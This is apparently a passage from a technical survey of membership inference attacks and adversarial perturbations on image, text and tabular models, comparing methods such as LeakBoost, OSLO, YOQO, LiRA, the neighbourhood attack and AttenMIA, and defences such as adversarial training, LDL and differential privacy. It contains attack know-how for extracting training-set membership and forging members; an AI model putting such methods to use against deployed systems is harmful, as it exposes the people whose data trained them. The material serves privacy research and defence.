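| Network | CIFAR-10, best other attack | CIFAR-10, LeakBoost | CIFAR-100, best other attack | CIFAR-100, LeakBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-4 | 1.01% | 11.80% | 1.49% | 10.60% |
| AlexNet | 1.28% | 20.15% | 1.56% | 30.49% |
| DenseNet | 1.25% | 2.24% | 1.53% | 1.54% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.25% | 0.95% | 1.66% | 1.86% |

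The gains are very large on two networks and small or absent on the other two. They also depend on the membership test. With three other tests, using the crafted image instead of the sample changed the results little and often made them worse.

One of the four competing attacks was the perturbation-size attack of Del Grosso and colleagues from the previous section. Its AUC on CIFAR-100 was between 0.50 and 0.68, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 in the original experiments. Kravchik Taub and colleagues used different networks, and they measured perturbations in L2 because the L∞ sizes clustered at 0 and 1. Despite these differences, the lower AUCs suggest that the original results may not carry over to other networks.

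On ViT-4, LeakBoost worked best with 80 steps, the smallest number tested, and its membership signal had almost disappeared by 200 steps. Kravchik Taub and colleagues suggest that a long search smooths out the small differences between members and non-members. Given enough steps, the search may match the activations of either kind of sample. Limiting the number of steps therefore serves partly the same purpose as limiting distance, although it doesn't keep the image near the sample.

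Kravchik Taub and colleagues used 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members to choose the number of steps, the step size and the layers for each network, but the attacker they describe has no access to individual training examples. Such an attacker would have to choose these settings on another model, and the instability the researchers observed on AlexNet suggests that this could be difficult.

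According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), the most realistic setting is one where the attacker has neither the target's weights nor the means to train shadow models. An attacker in that setting could not use any of the attacks in this section.

### Regularisation or a measuring scale

Canary improved on LiRA with a uniform perturbation limit for all CIFAR images, but a uniform limit made OSLO ineffective. The results differ because the two attacks use different evidence of membership.

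Canary uses the target's confidence at the crafted query as evidence of membership. LiRA's test compares that confidence with the IN and OUT models' confidences at the same query, so the calibration for each sample happens after the move. The distance itself does not count for or against membership. The limit only keeps the search from exploiting accidental features of the shadow models, just as regularisation keeps a model from fitting accidental features of its training data. AMIA's limit has the same purpose.

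OSLO treats a label that survives a perturbation of a certain size as evidence of membership. That size is meaningful only relative to the size that fools models not trained on the sample, so the attacker has to calibrate the test by choosing the distance. YOQO's penalty is closer to this use of distance as a measure, because it is meant to keep the query inside the IN models' boundary when the attacker has no IN models.

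More shadow models should affect the two kinds of limit differently. For linear scores, a standard result in learning theory bounds the gap between a query's fit to N shadow models and its performance on new ones by an amount proportional to ε/√N, so four times as many shadow models would allow a regularising limit twice as large. Wen and colleagues varied ε and the number of shadow models only separately, so it is unclear whether Canary's best ε grows this way. They think queries without a limit should be possible in principle, but Canary was the most successful method they found.

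With extra models, an attacker using OSLO could locate the OUT boundary more precisely and use a smaller safety margin, but a larger distance would still not be safe. In the linear example, even an attacker who knew both models exactly would have to stop between 0.4 and 1 when moving in that direction.

This suggests choosing the limit according to its purpose. If it acts as a regulariser, the attacker can hold out some shadow models and pick the ε that works best on them, as one would choose regularisation strength for any model. If it serves as a measuring scale, the attacker needs a separate distance for each sample and some known non-members to check the false-positive rate.

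## How do robust training and defences change what leaks?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted networks without special protection. Defences can increase or reduce how much these attacks reveal. Adversarial training, which protects against adversarial examples, often makes members easier to identify.

### Keeping the label throughout a ball

Ordinary training lowers the loss at each training point. Adversarial training lowers the highest loss anywhere in the ball of radius ε around each training point:

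minimise the average, over the training points, of the maximum of L(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Each step of adversarial training uses a short PGD search to approximate the maximum loss within distance ε. If training succeeds, few members have a boundary distance below ε. The training objective doesn't include non-members, so their distances depend on how well the robustness carries over to new points.

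The linear example shows what an attacker can gain from this. At (1, 1), the IN model's score was 5 and the OUT model's was 2. The logistic function turns these scores into confidences of 99% and 88%, a gap of 11 points. At the worst point within an L2 distance of 0.7, the scores are 1.5 and −1.5, and the confidences are 82% and 18%, a gap of 64 points. With a radius of 0.2 or 1.2, the gap would be only 25 points.

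Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, based an attack on this difference. The attacker runs PGD on the sample with the ε that the target's developers used in training, then checks the target's confidence in the correct label at the resulting point. High confidence suggests that the sample was in the training set.

The next table compares the accuracy of this attack with that of one that uses the network's confidence on the original image. Both were tested on an equal mix of members and non-members, against undefended networks and networks trained with the PGD method of Madry and colleagues. The Yale Face dataset contains photographs of 38 people under varying light.

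| Dataset | ε | Undefended, original image | Adversarially trained, original image | Adversarially trained, perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 8/255 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 57.1% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.4% | 74.9% | 75.7% |

The gap in PGD's success rate between training and test images explains most of the CIFAR-10 result. PGD at 8/255 left the robust network wrong on 3.9% of training images and 53.4% of test images. An attacker who only checked whether the label survived would therefore have an advantage of 49.5 points and an accuracy of 74.7%. Also using the network's confidence adds only one point. On the undefended network, PGD at this limit succeeded on every image, so checking whether the label survived would reveal nothing about membership.

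However, an attacker can exploit the CIFAR-10 network without the perturbation, because the confidence on the original image works almost as well. Adversarial training had lowered test accuracy from 95.0% to 87.3% while training accuracy stayed near 100%, so the gap between members and non-members had grown even on unperturbed images. On the other two datasets, the perturbation added six or seven points.

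Leakage also increased with ε. The table shows CIFAR-10 networks that the researchers trained and attacked at the same limit.

| ε | Test accuracy | Test accuracy under PGD | Attack on original image | Attack on perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.0% | – | 57.4% | – |
| 2/255 | 93.7% | 82.2% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| 4/255 | 91.2% | 70.0% | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 46.6% | 74.9% | 75.7% |

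Accuracy on perturbed training images was at least 96% at every distance limit. As the limit increased, the network still classified nearly all members correctly under every perturbation within it, but did so for fewer and fewer non-members.

Two further experiments link the leakage to the training method. Song and colleagues varied how many training images they perturbed, and the attack on original images was right 57.4% of the time when they perturbed none, 67.2% when they perturbed half, and 74.9% when they perturbed all. They also removed ten images at a time and retrained, which changed the robust network's confidence on the missing images more than the undefended network's.

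The attacker needs only a rough idea of the ε used in training. On Yale Face networks trained with ε = 8/255, the attack worked best with limits of 9/255 and 10/255. An attacker can also make one targeted example for each wrong label to learn about the boundary with every other class. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack's average accuracy from 76.7% to 78.7%.

The comparison with undefended networks may exaggerate the effect. Song and colleagues tried the perturbed-image attack on the undefended CIFAR-10 network only at a limit of 8/255, which is large enough to change every label. A smaller limit might have revealed more. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy and did not report TPR at a low FPR, so their results don't show how many members an attacker could identify with confidence.

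### Robustness without extra leakage

Song and colleagues also tested three defences that train on a provable upper bound on the loss within the ball, instead of on the examples that PGD finds. On Yale Face, an attack on one of these networks identified membership with 76.1% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, no attack on the three networks exceeded 52.7%, below the undefended network's 57.1%.

The Fashion-MNIST networks labelled only 75% to 90% of their training data correctly. When a network fits its members poorly, its outputs on them can differ only slightly from its outputs on other samples. The same pattern appeared when the researchers applied one of these defences to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Attack accuracy rose from 71.5% without the defence to 78.5% at ε = 0.75/255, then fell to 72.7% at 1.5/255 as the network fitted its training images less well.

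Making robustness carry over to new points is a more attractive way to reduce leakage. Song and colleagues added a penalty that keeps a network's outputs on original and perturbed images similar. On Yale Face, test accuracy under PGD rose from 77.6% to 88.5%, and the membership attack's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.1%, which is still higher than for the undefended network. On Fashion-MNIST, attack accuracy fell to 51.5%, but accuracy on the training images also dropped from 99.9% to 89.0%, so the weaker fit to the training data may explain much of the fall in attack accuracy.

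*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the conflict between robustness and privacy as a broad trade-off that holds for both empirical and provable defences. This claim is too strong given the Fashion-MNIST results, and Song and colleagues themselves left open whether the conflict is fundamental.

A related conflict appears in model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct training data instead of testing whether a given sample was in it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) finds that recent defences protect against model inversion by making networks rely on features that adversarial perturbations can easily change. This suggests that protecting training data can reduce robustness, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true for membership inference.

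### Why adversarial training seemed to weaken OSLO

Peng and colleagues tested whether adversarial training defeats OSLO, which treats a label that survives the crafted perturbation as a sign of membership. They used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 target adversarially trained at ε = 4/255. A lower stopping threshold τ means a larger perturbation.

| Target | Shadow models | τ | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
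| Undefended | Undefended | 0.01 | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| Undefended | Undefended | 0.001 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | Undefended | 0.001 | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 0.001 | 15.7% | 0.7% |

The attack flagged more than half of the non-members as members when it used undefended shadow models, so a positive result was weak evidence of membership. With adversarially trained shadow models, it found twice as many members as it did on the undefended target, with slightly fewer false alarms.

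Adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from non-members as well as members. Suppose a sample's distance to the boundary is 0.4 on an undefended OUT model and 1 on an undefended IN model, and adversarial training raises these to 1.2 and 2. A query at distance 0.7 separates the undefended models, but both robust models still label it correctly. The gap between the robust models is larger, at 0.8 instead of 0.6, but the attacker needs a perturbation between 1.2 and 2 to detect it.

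This reconciles the result with Song and colleagues' findings. Their attacker knew the ε used in training and ran PGD on the target itself, so the perturbation was the right size. OSLO's attacker has to estimate the size from shadow models, and undefended shadow models lead to the wrong size. An attacker with some known non-members would notice the problem, because about half of the crafted queries for those samples would fail to fool the target.

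Adversarial training therefore protects privacy only against an attacker who does not imitate it. It also lowered the target model's test accuracy from 82.6% to 73.8% and increased training time from 23 to 85 minutes.

### Averaging over noise

Other defences are designed to hide the boundary distance. *LDL* (Rajabi, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2022) proposes one that requires no retraining. For each query, the service adds random noise to many copies of the input, averages the model's outputs on them and returns the label with the highest average. This is meant to keep the label constant within a sphere around the query, so that members and non-members need similar perturbations to change their labels.

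The sphere can't have the same radius everywhere, because inputs next to the decision boundary must have a different label nearby. LDL therefore protects members only if averaging makes the distances of members and non-members more alike. It would not do so in the linear example, because the noise cancels out on average and the distances on the IN and OUT models remain about 1 and 0.4. In a deep network, LDL presumably helps by smoothing out bends that training put in the boundary around individual samples.

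Rajabi and colleagues tested LDL against HopSkipJump on four image datasets. Attack accuracy fell to about 50% when the attacker used the model's predicted label in place of the unknown correct one, but only to about the accuracy of the gap attack when the attacker knew the correct label. The gap attack predicts that every sample the model classifies correctly is a member. More noise gave more protection but lowered test accuracy.

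LDL can also make the gap attack more accurate. On Location, a dataset of yes-or-no features, LDL flips features at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. With a flip probability of 1.1%, the reported attack accuracy fell from 92.5% to 80.3%. But the model's accuracy on non-members fell from 55% to 15.5%, while its accuracy on members was still 98.5%. From these figures, the gap attack, which ignores distance, would be right 91.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% without LDL and 80.3% for the reported attack with LDL.

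Wu and colleagues found that LDL greatly weakened boundary attacks on CIFAR-10 in most settings but hardly affected YOQO, their attack that sends a single crafted query. They suggest that YOQO depends less on exact distances.

The linear example suggests a more specific reason, which is that LDL's noise mostly changes labels close to the boundary. Suppose LDL adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate and averages 200 copies, the number Wu and colleagues used. The averaged score then has a standard deviation of about 0.35. HopSkipJump sends many queries close to the boundary. At a distance of 0.02 from it, the true score is 0.1 from zero, so the returned label would be right just 61% of the time. YOQO's query at r = 0.7 has a score of 1.5 on the IN model and −1.5 on the OUT model, so this noise would almost never change either label. In a deep network, where the useful area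 may be much smaller, stronger noise could still hide the difference between the two models.

Some defences change only the confidence scores. MemGuard, for example, alters them to mislead membership classifiers. Both Wu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues found it ineffective against their label-only attacks, which don't use the scores.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one sample can influence the trained model. Take two training sets that differ in one sample, and any set S of possible trained models. Training is differentially private with privacy parameter p and a small allowance d if

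P(first training set gives a model in S) ≤ eᵖ · P(second training set gives a model in S) + d

and the same holds with the training sets swapped. If S is the set of models that lead an attacker to answer "member", the condition becomes

TPR ≤ eᵖ · FPR + d

This bound applies however the attacker crafts the query and however far the query is from the sample. With p = 1 and a negligible d, an attacker with an FPR of 1% can have a TPR of at most about 2.7%. Once p exceeds 4.6, the bound at that FPR is above 100%, so it no longer limits the TPR.

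The usual training method shortens each sample's gradient to at most a fixed length, then adds random noise. The shortening is the same operation as the L2 projection described earlier, and it limits how far any one sample can move the weights. The noise hides the influence that remains.

Wen and colleagues ran LiRA and their Canary attack against ResNet-18 networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR when the attacker has both IN and OUT models. Random guessing would give a TPR of 1%.

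| Training | LiRA | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.05% | 19.34% |
| Gradients shortened, no noise | 9.41% | 9.93% |
| Gradients shortened, noise added, p = 100 | 1.18% | 1.81% |

The networks in the last two rows also used a different normalisation method, so shortening the gradients may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 9%. With noise added, both attacks performed close to chance, but the network's test accuracy fell from 88% to 44%.

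The formal guarantee cannot explain this protection. With p = 100, the factor eᵖ is about 3 × 10⁴³, so the bound would allow a perfect attack. The noise defeated these two attacks in practice, but a better attack might succeed. A network with 44% test accuracy has probably not fitted its training images closely, which would reduce leakage as in the Fashion-MNIST experiments.

Ordinary measures against overfitting can also reduce leakage, as Jebreel and Sánchez found with LiRA, but they give no guarantee. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) note that models that are not overfitted can still leak information about a small subset of their training data, and that differential privacy often reduces accuracy a lot. They propose defences aimed at the vulnerable samples. This could reduce accuracy less than adding noise to protect every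 sample, but identifying the vulnerable samples once may not be enough. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the most exposed samples from the training data made others vulnerable.

Differential privacy may also affect robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) and Boenisch and colleagues (2021), who found that aspects of private training can make models more vulnerable to adversarial examples. It also cites Zhang and Bu (2023), who found that differentially private models can be robust.

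### Perturbations that imitate membership

Small perturbations can also make a non-member look like a member. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a non-member and searches the L∞ ball around it for the point where the model is most confident in the correct label. The search uses PGD to raise that confidence instead of lowering it. Many membership attacks treat high confidence as a sign of membership, so several of them can misclassify the same perturbed image as a member.

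With perturbations limited to 4/255, forged members looked more like members than genuine ones did in 94.5% of random pairs on CIFAR-10 and 61.4% on CIFAR-100. Reversing ordinary PGD gave 94.0% and 59.2%, so the refinements to the search made little difference.

Gao and colleagues tested attacks that use confidence scores, but boundary-distance attacks may have the same weakness. In the linear example, moving the sample by 0.6 directly away from the OUT model's boundary increases its distance to that boundary from 0.4 to 1, the same as the original sample's distance to the IN model's boundary.

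This matters when people use membership inference as evidence. Someone could invisibly perturb their own photographs and then accuse a company of training on them. The main version of the attack requires access to the model's weights.

The loss changes less around forged members than around genuine ones, so forged members can be detected, though not perfectly. Among images with confidence between 95% and 98%, the loss gradient had an average length of 0.58 for forged members and 0.93 for genuine ones. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on this difference had an AUC of 0.91 with access to the weights and about 0.82 with confidence scores alone.

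Gao and colleagues also suggest that an organisation could release forged members to confuse attackers. This might mislead someone trying to work out what a training set contains. It would not protect a person whose original record the attacker already has, because the attacker can still test that record and the forgeries don't change how the model responds to it.

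## How can closeness be limited for text and tables?

A pixel value can change by as little as 1/255, but words have no equivalent small step. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. An attacker with the model's weights can take a gradient step on those numbers, as PGD does on pixels, but the result usually doesn't match any token's embedding, so it corresponds to no text.

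Projecting the perturbed point onto the nearest real token doesn't help much. After a short step, the nearest token is still the original one, so the text doesn't change. After a longer step, the nearest token is a different word, and the length of the step is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Norms also require two inputs of the same length, so they can't measure the effect of adding a word.

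### Substitutes for a norm

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It is called Levenshtein distance when it counts characters, but it can also count words or tokens. A cruder measure is the share of words replaced.

| Change | Character edits | Words replaced | Correct English | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "now" to "not" | 1 | 1 of 7 | Yes | No |
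| "safe" to "saef" | 2 | 1 of 7 | No | Yes |
| "is" to "are" | 3 | 1 of 7 | No | Yes |
| "safe" to "harmless" | 6 | 1 of 7 | Yes | Roughly |

Of the four changes, only the smallest edit reverses the meaning. All four replace the same share of words, and a grammar checker would accept the reversal but reject two harmless changes. "Children can now take the drug safely" means much the same as the original but differs from it in all seven word positions.

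Sentence embeddings are meant to measure meaning more directly. A neural network turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), and the attacker computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96. This measure is also imperfect, because two sentences that differ only by the word "not" may get similar embeddings.

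Text attacks usually enforce such limits by proposing a replacement, running the checks and discarding the candidate if it fails. They can't try every combination of replacements, because with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word text has about 600,000 versions with one word replaced and 170 billion with two.

### Tightening the limits to match human judgement

TextFooler, a well-known attack from 2019, replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of a text. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling" in one film review, and "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick" in another. *Elephant in the Room* (2020)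 found that most text attacks fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the original label.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its limits until people, on average, roughly agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole sentences, and rejected changes that introduced new errors detected by a grammar checker. On five datasets, the success rate against BERT, a widely used language model, fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

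The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in success. Removing it raised success again to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points. Much of the original success therefore came from replacements that were not close synonyms.

Looser limits had also made TextFooler's search look better than an older genetic algorithm. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher, but when Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, the genetic algorithm did slightly better, at 95.0% against 91.1% with the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones. The genetic algorithm needed at least forty times as many queries.

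Both searches only swap single words and cannot produce a paraphrase like the one about children above, so their low success rates do not prove that BERT is robust to changes that preserve meaning.

### Guarantees within an edit distance

Two papers from 2025 prove that a classifier's label cannot change within a given edit distance. The classifier in *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes many copies of a text, deletes random tokens from each, labels the shortened copies and returns the most common label.

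Suppose each token has a fixed 90% chance of deletion, and 97% of the shortened copies of a text get the correct label. If an attacker replaces six tokens, the chance that deletion removes all six is 0.9⁶, or 53.1%, and the remaining text could then equally have come from the original. At most 3% of the original's copies get a wrong label, so at least 50.1% of the changed text's copies still get the correct one, and the majority label stays correct. With seven replacements, the bound falls to 44.8%, which no longer guarantees a correct majority. The bound is no worse if the attacker inserts or deletes tokens instead.

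At a deletion rate of 50%, the same calculation cannot guarantee the label against even one replacement. But a rate of 90% leaves about two words of a 20-word sentence, which may not be enough to classify it. Longer texts can still be classified with a larger share of their words deleted, so Huang and colleagues let the rate depend on length, which requires a more complicated proof. They must also estimate the vote from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

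They report that the median number of texts covered by the guarantee grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. A gain of that size can amount to only about five more edits, because the number of possible texts grows very quickly with distance. For example, a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 10³² versions with five tokens replaced.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) obtains guarantees without random sampling. The usual method for images tracks a box of possible inputs through the network. This gives no useful guarantee for text, because the attacker may put any character in any position, so the box has to contain every text of that length.

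Their method instead bounds how much a single character edit can change the gap between the correct label's score and any other label's. If the gap is 2.5 and one edit can change it by at most 1, two edits cannot change the label. Dividing the gap by the largest possible change also gave the boundary distance of a linear classifier, but there distance was measured by a norm instead of in edits. On AG-News, a set of short news texts sorted by topic, the method guaranteed a correct label for 38.80% of texts at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. The true robust accuracy may be higher because the method multiplies the worst cases of the network's layers. It covers only convolutional classifiers, which are simpler than today's language models.

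Whether such a guarantee is desirable depends on the task. Changing one character rarely changes the topic of a news story. But a model that classifies whether a text describes a drug as safe should change its answer when "now safe" becomes "not safe", and a guarantee at distance 1 would prevent that. The digit classifier that was provably robust at 0.4 had the same problem.

### Neighbouring texts as a test of membership

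Measuring boundary distance is difficult for text. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) gives two reasons: language lacks the continuity of images, and language models are usually much larger than image models, which makes adversarial examples harder to craft. Most attacks on language models use the loss instead, which is low when the model assigns high probability to each successive word.

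The neighbourhood attack of Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, adds a perturbation to calibrate the loss for each text. It flags a text x as a member if

loss(x) − average loss of the neighbours of x < γ

where a neighbour is a copy of x with one or more words replaced, and γ is the cut-off. Suppose a member has a loss of 3.0 and its neighbours average 3.6, while a simple non-member has a loss of 1.5 and its neighbours average 1.6. A cut-off on the raw loss would flag the non-member first. The differences are −0.6 and −0.1, so the neighbourhood attack flags the member first. Xu's comparison of an image with shifted copies of itself works in the same way.

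Replacement words should keep the text's meaning close to the original. If BERT fills the gap in "The movie was ___" without being given the original word, "great", it may well produce "bad". Mattern and colleagues therefore gave BERT the original word's embedding with 70% of it randomly erased. They used the 100 most suitable neighbours of each text.

It isn't obvious in advance how many words to replace. A neighbour should be as plausible as the original, which favours replacing few words. But if the two texts are too similar, the model may give them almost the same loss even when the original was in the training data. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR on versions of GPT-2, a small language model, that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on each kind of text.

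| Text | Loss alone | One word replaced | Two words | Three words | Ideal reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 3.50% | 8.29% | 4.09% | 4.18% | 18.90% |
| Tweets | 2.08% | 7.35% | 4.86% | 4.37% | 13.90% |
| Wikipedia | 1.06% | 2.32% | 1.76% | 1.44% | 11.70% |

Replacing one word clearly worked best. Replacing a second word probably adds differences in loss unrelated to training, because only some texts have good substitutes for two words. Averaging over many neighbours of the same text can't remove that variation between texts. The best number of replacements may be higher for long documents, where one word is a much smaller share of the text, but the experiment did not vary length separately.

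The number of neighbours also affects the TPR. On news, the TPR rose from 2.98% with five neighbours to 8.29% with 100, but the attacker needed about twenty times as many queries.

The last column of the table shows an attack that compares each text's loss with its loss under an ideal reference model, which is a second model trained on other texts from the same source. Mattern and colleagues call their own attack competitive with this one, but at 1% FPR it found less than half as many members on news and a fifth as many on Wikipedia. It did better only on news at 0.01% FPR, where it found 0.29% of members and the reference attack found 0.16%. Unlike the reference attack, theirs needs no similar data, and it beat reference models trained on less closely matched texts.

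The rule also assumes that the neighbours were not in the training data, but near-duplicates make it unclear what counts as a member (see the next section).

### Perturbing attention and perturbing weights

Two attacks from 2026 use values from inside the model. One of them, *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026), uses the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the next one. The attacker drops some tokens, replaces some with unrelated ones, or puts an unrelated text in front, and measures how much the attention weights change. A small neural network, trained on texts of known membership, predicts membership from these changes. A second version of the attack compares attention between successive layers, without perturbing the text.

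The perturbations are large by the standards of the neighbourhood attack. In one demonstration the researchers dropped seven tokens, which is 22% of a 32-token passage but 5% of a 128-token one. In another they hid the first tokens of a text one after another. The shift in attention grew until they had hidden six or seven and then shrank, so a larger perturbation does not always produce a larger response. They did not test how well each perturbation size separates members from non-members.

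Zaree and colleagues also contradict themselves about the direction of the effect, writing in one place that members' attention shifts more under perturbation and in another that it stays more stable. A trained classifier can use a difference in either direction, but the memorisation explanation can't hold for both.

The table gives AUCs for one model, Pythia-6.9B. WikiMIA and MIMIR are public collections of texts for testing such attacks.

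| Test texts | Loss-based score (perplexity) | AttenMIA, no perturbation | AttenMIA, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32 tokens | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| WikiMIA, 128 tokens | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| MIMIR, GitHub code | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MIMIR, PubMed articles | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| MIMIR, Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| MIMIR, web pages | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Perturbation helped on MIMIR but not on WikiMIA. The gain seems to come from combining the three kinds of perturbation, since using each kind alone on a smaller Pythia model gave an average AUC of 0.77 on MIMIR, compared with 0.76 without perturbation.

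G-Drift, by Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, leaves the text alone and perturbs the model. For a question and its answer, the attacker takes one gradient step on the weights that raises the loss:

new weights = old weights + 0.01 · ∇L

The attacker then compares the model's loss, its score for the answer and its internal activity before and after the step. A simple classifier, again trained on known members and non-members, uses these comparisons to decide whether the sample is a member. The step has no distance limit. The weights move by 0.01 times the length of the gradient, so they move farther when the sample's loss is steep.

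Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on the members and obtained AUCs between 0.90 and 1.00. But the step itself contributed little. On one model, leaving out the measurements taken after it lowered the AUC only from 0.960 to 0.950. The paper's account of the signal is also inconsistent. One important measurement is the change in the model's internal activity along a randomly chosen direction. On average, this change was smaller for members than for non-members (0.332 against 0.505 after rescaling), but in an example about the Eiffel Tower it was more than ten times as large for the member.

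### Did the test detect membership?

Many tests of attacks on language models take members and non-members from different periods or topics. An attack can then score well by recognising newer events or different vocabulary, without learning anything about the training data. According to Ranjan and colleagues' summary of earlier studies, many reported successes came from differences in date, and accuracy often fell to nearly random once researchers removed those differences.

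WikiMIA has this flaw because its members come from Wikipedia articles that existed before the models were trained, and its non-members come from articles about later events. MIMIR takes both groups from the same collection, the Pile, so they match much more closely. On Wikipedia text and the same Pythia model, AttenMIA with perturbation had a TPR of 66.0% at 1% FPR on 32-token WikiMIA passages and 20.7% on MIMIR. The passages may also differ in length, but a drop this large suggests that much of the WikiMIA result comes from the difference in dates between members and non-members.

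Even the MIMIR figures may reflect more than membership. Some versions of MIMIR exclude non-members that share many phrases with the training data, so members and non-members again differ in their text. Zaree and colleagues don't say which version they used, and the AUC of 0.88 for a simple loss-based score on GitHub code is suspiciously high. They could check by running AttenMIA on a model trained on neither group. If it still separated the groups, it would be detecting something other than membership.

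Ranjan and colleagues say that the members and non-members in their test of G-Drift come from the same distribution, but the non-members are facts from after the model's original training or questions with wrong answers. A model may well prefer "Paris" to "Lyon" as the capital of France whether or not the fine-tuning data contained that question, so the attack may be detecting true or familiar statements rather than membership.

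Mattern and colleagues matched members and non-members more closely by dividing each collection into two halves and training on one. The neighbourhood attack's AUC was 0.79 on news, 0.77 on tweets and 0.62 on Wikipedia. These models were fine-tuned on at most 150,000 short texts. Ranjan and colleagues cite a large 2025 study of models trained from scratch on much larger collections, in which even strong attacks with reference models had limited success.

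### Scaling the perturbation for tables

The columns of a table have different units. Noise of size 1 changes a person's age by a year but their income by only a dollar, so a single ε for all columns would make no sense. The usual remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation, which measures how widely its values are spread. If the standard deviation is 12 years for age and $20,000 for income, noise at a scale of 0.1 typically changes age by about 1.2 years and income by about $2,000.

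*TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) uses noise of this kind in a label-only attack. The attack targets a model that reads a table of labelled records as part of its input and predicts labels for new records without further training. A member here is a record in that table, not in the training data. The attacker adds noise to a record many times, counts how often the predicted label stays the same, and compares this count with the counts from 128 other input tables, half of which contain the record.

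The attack barely worked, with an average AUC of 0.55 and a TPR of 1.4% at 1% FPR. An attacker who could see confidence scores had an AUC of 0.73 and a TPR of 9.9%. The size of the noise made little difference. On a dataset of German credit applicants, the AUC rose from 0.530 at a noise scale of 0.05 to 0.546 at 0.5. That was the largest scale tested, so more noise might help slightly, but Wahdany and colleagues are probably right that the main obstacle is seeing only labels.

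A different perturbation revealed far more about membership, even though the attacker saw only predicted labels. The attacker leaves the record unchanged and adds mislabelled copies of it to the input table until the prediction flips. Members need more copies because the table already contains them with the correct label. Using the number of copies as a kind of distance gave an AUC of 0.81 and a TPR of 29.7%. The attack requires the ability to add records to the table.

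Scaling noise by spread does not work for categories, because a column that stores occupations as code numbers has no meaningful value between 2 and 3. Scaled noise can also produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience, unless the attacker checks for them.

If every column is a yes-or-no answer, the attacker can only flip answers. Flipping k of them gives a perturbation with an L0 and L1 size of k, an L2 size of √k and an L∞ size of 1. L0, L1 and L2 therefore rank perturbations identically, while L∞ is the same whether the attacker flips one answer or a hundred.

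Wu and colleagues tested YOQO, their attack that uses a single crafted query, on two such datasets. Location records the places people visited, and Purchase100 records what they bought. The table gives membership inference accuracy.

| Attack | Location | Purchase100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | 70.94% | 63.89% |
| Boundary attack | 82.27% | 74.17% |
| YOQO online | 77.50% | 68.28% |
| YOQO offline | 83.25% | 70.00% |

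The offline version led on Location by only one point, or about five of the 500 samples in each test. On Purchase100, both versions trailed the boundary attack by at least four points. Wu and colleagues suggest that these results arise because tables have fewer dimensions than images and restrict the query more, or because the simpler networks they used for tables suit the attack less well.

The offline version also beat the online one on both tabular datasets, even though it has no IN models. On every image dataset in the comparison, the online version did at least as well. Only the offline version penalises distance from the original record. That penalty may matter more for tables, where a query soon stops resembling any real record as it moves away from the original.

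## Does a positive result concern the exact sample or its neighbours?

Suppose a photographer takes two pictures a second apart, and a company trains a model on only the first. The second picture is a non-member, but a membership inference attack may well flag it as a member.

In the linear example, a near-copy of (1, 1) at (1, 0.9) has an L2 boundary distance of 0.92 on the model trained on (1, 1) and 0.32 on the model trained without it. The distances for (1, 1) itself are 1 and 0.4. An attacker who expects about 0.32 from a non-member and measures 0.92 will therefore call the near-copy a member.

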